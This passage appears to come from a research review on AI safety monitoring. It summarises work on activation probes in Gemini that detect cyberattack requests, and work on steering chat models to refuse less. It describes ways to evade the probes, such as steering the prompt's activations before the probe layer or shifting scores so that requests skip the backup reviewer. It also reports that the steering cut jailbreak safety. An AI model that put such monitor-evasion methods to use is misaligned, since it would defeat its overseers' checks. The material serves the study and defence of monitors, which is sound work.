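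Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. A design that takes the highest score from any token, instead of an average, worked better on long prompts because a long harmless context could not dilute a short harmful passage.

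Their best results came from relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest to a language model. The language model decided roughly 8% of cases, and the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide. But this design depends on the probe's extreme scores being right. A large shift in the score, up or down, could keep a request from reaching the language model.

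Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Their probes score only the user's input, so steering only the reply would not change the score of a first request, but steering the prompt's tokens at a layer before the probe's could.

### Steering against unnecessary refusals

The interaction between steering and monitoring would matter most if a developer steered a model to refuse less and relied on a monitor to catch harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested the steering part of this setup, using five methods to reduce unnecessary refusals in four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then measured safety on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 combinations of harmful requests and jailbreak prompts.

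One method starts with a false-refusal vector, which is the average activation on harmless requests that sound dangerous minus the average on ordinary harmless ones. To protect safety, it removes the vector's component along the standard refusal direction and ablates only the remainder, which is at a right angle to that direction. The table shows the results before and after steering. Safety is one minus Llama Guard 2's harmfulness score for the replies.

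| Model | Dangerous-sounding harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

Safety on plain harmful requests barely fell in Llama-3.1-8B and rose slightly in the other three models, but safety against jailbreaks fell in all four. Testing only plain requests would have made the steering look safe.

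Adding an ordinary difference in means lowered safety under jailbreaks somewhat more, by 0.15 to 0.28, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 for the method with the right angle. The right angle may have helped a little, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. That method also ablates a vector instead of adding one, and in three of the four models it reduced unnecessary refusals by less.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make the model represent harmful requests as harmless, so steering towards compliance affects both harm detection and behaviour. In Qwen, they found that the last-token activations of harmful requests with jailbreaks were close to those of harmless requests, but they looked only at the two directions of greatest variance. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, because activations at the last token mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. Two requests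 that the model is about to answer could have similar activations there even if the model still represents one of them as harmful at the end of the instruction.

If so, a monitor that reads the end of the instruction might still catch many of the requests that the steered model answers. Goyal and Daumé measured the replies but did not run such a monitor. One could test this by scoring their 2,500 jailbreak requests with and without steering, using a threshold set on harmless requests to give the same false-alarm rate. Random vectors of the same size would again be a useful control, and adjusting the threshold for the steered model would show how much of any loss in detection comes from a simple shift in scores.
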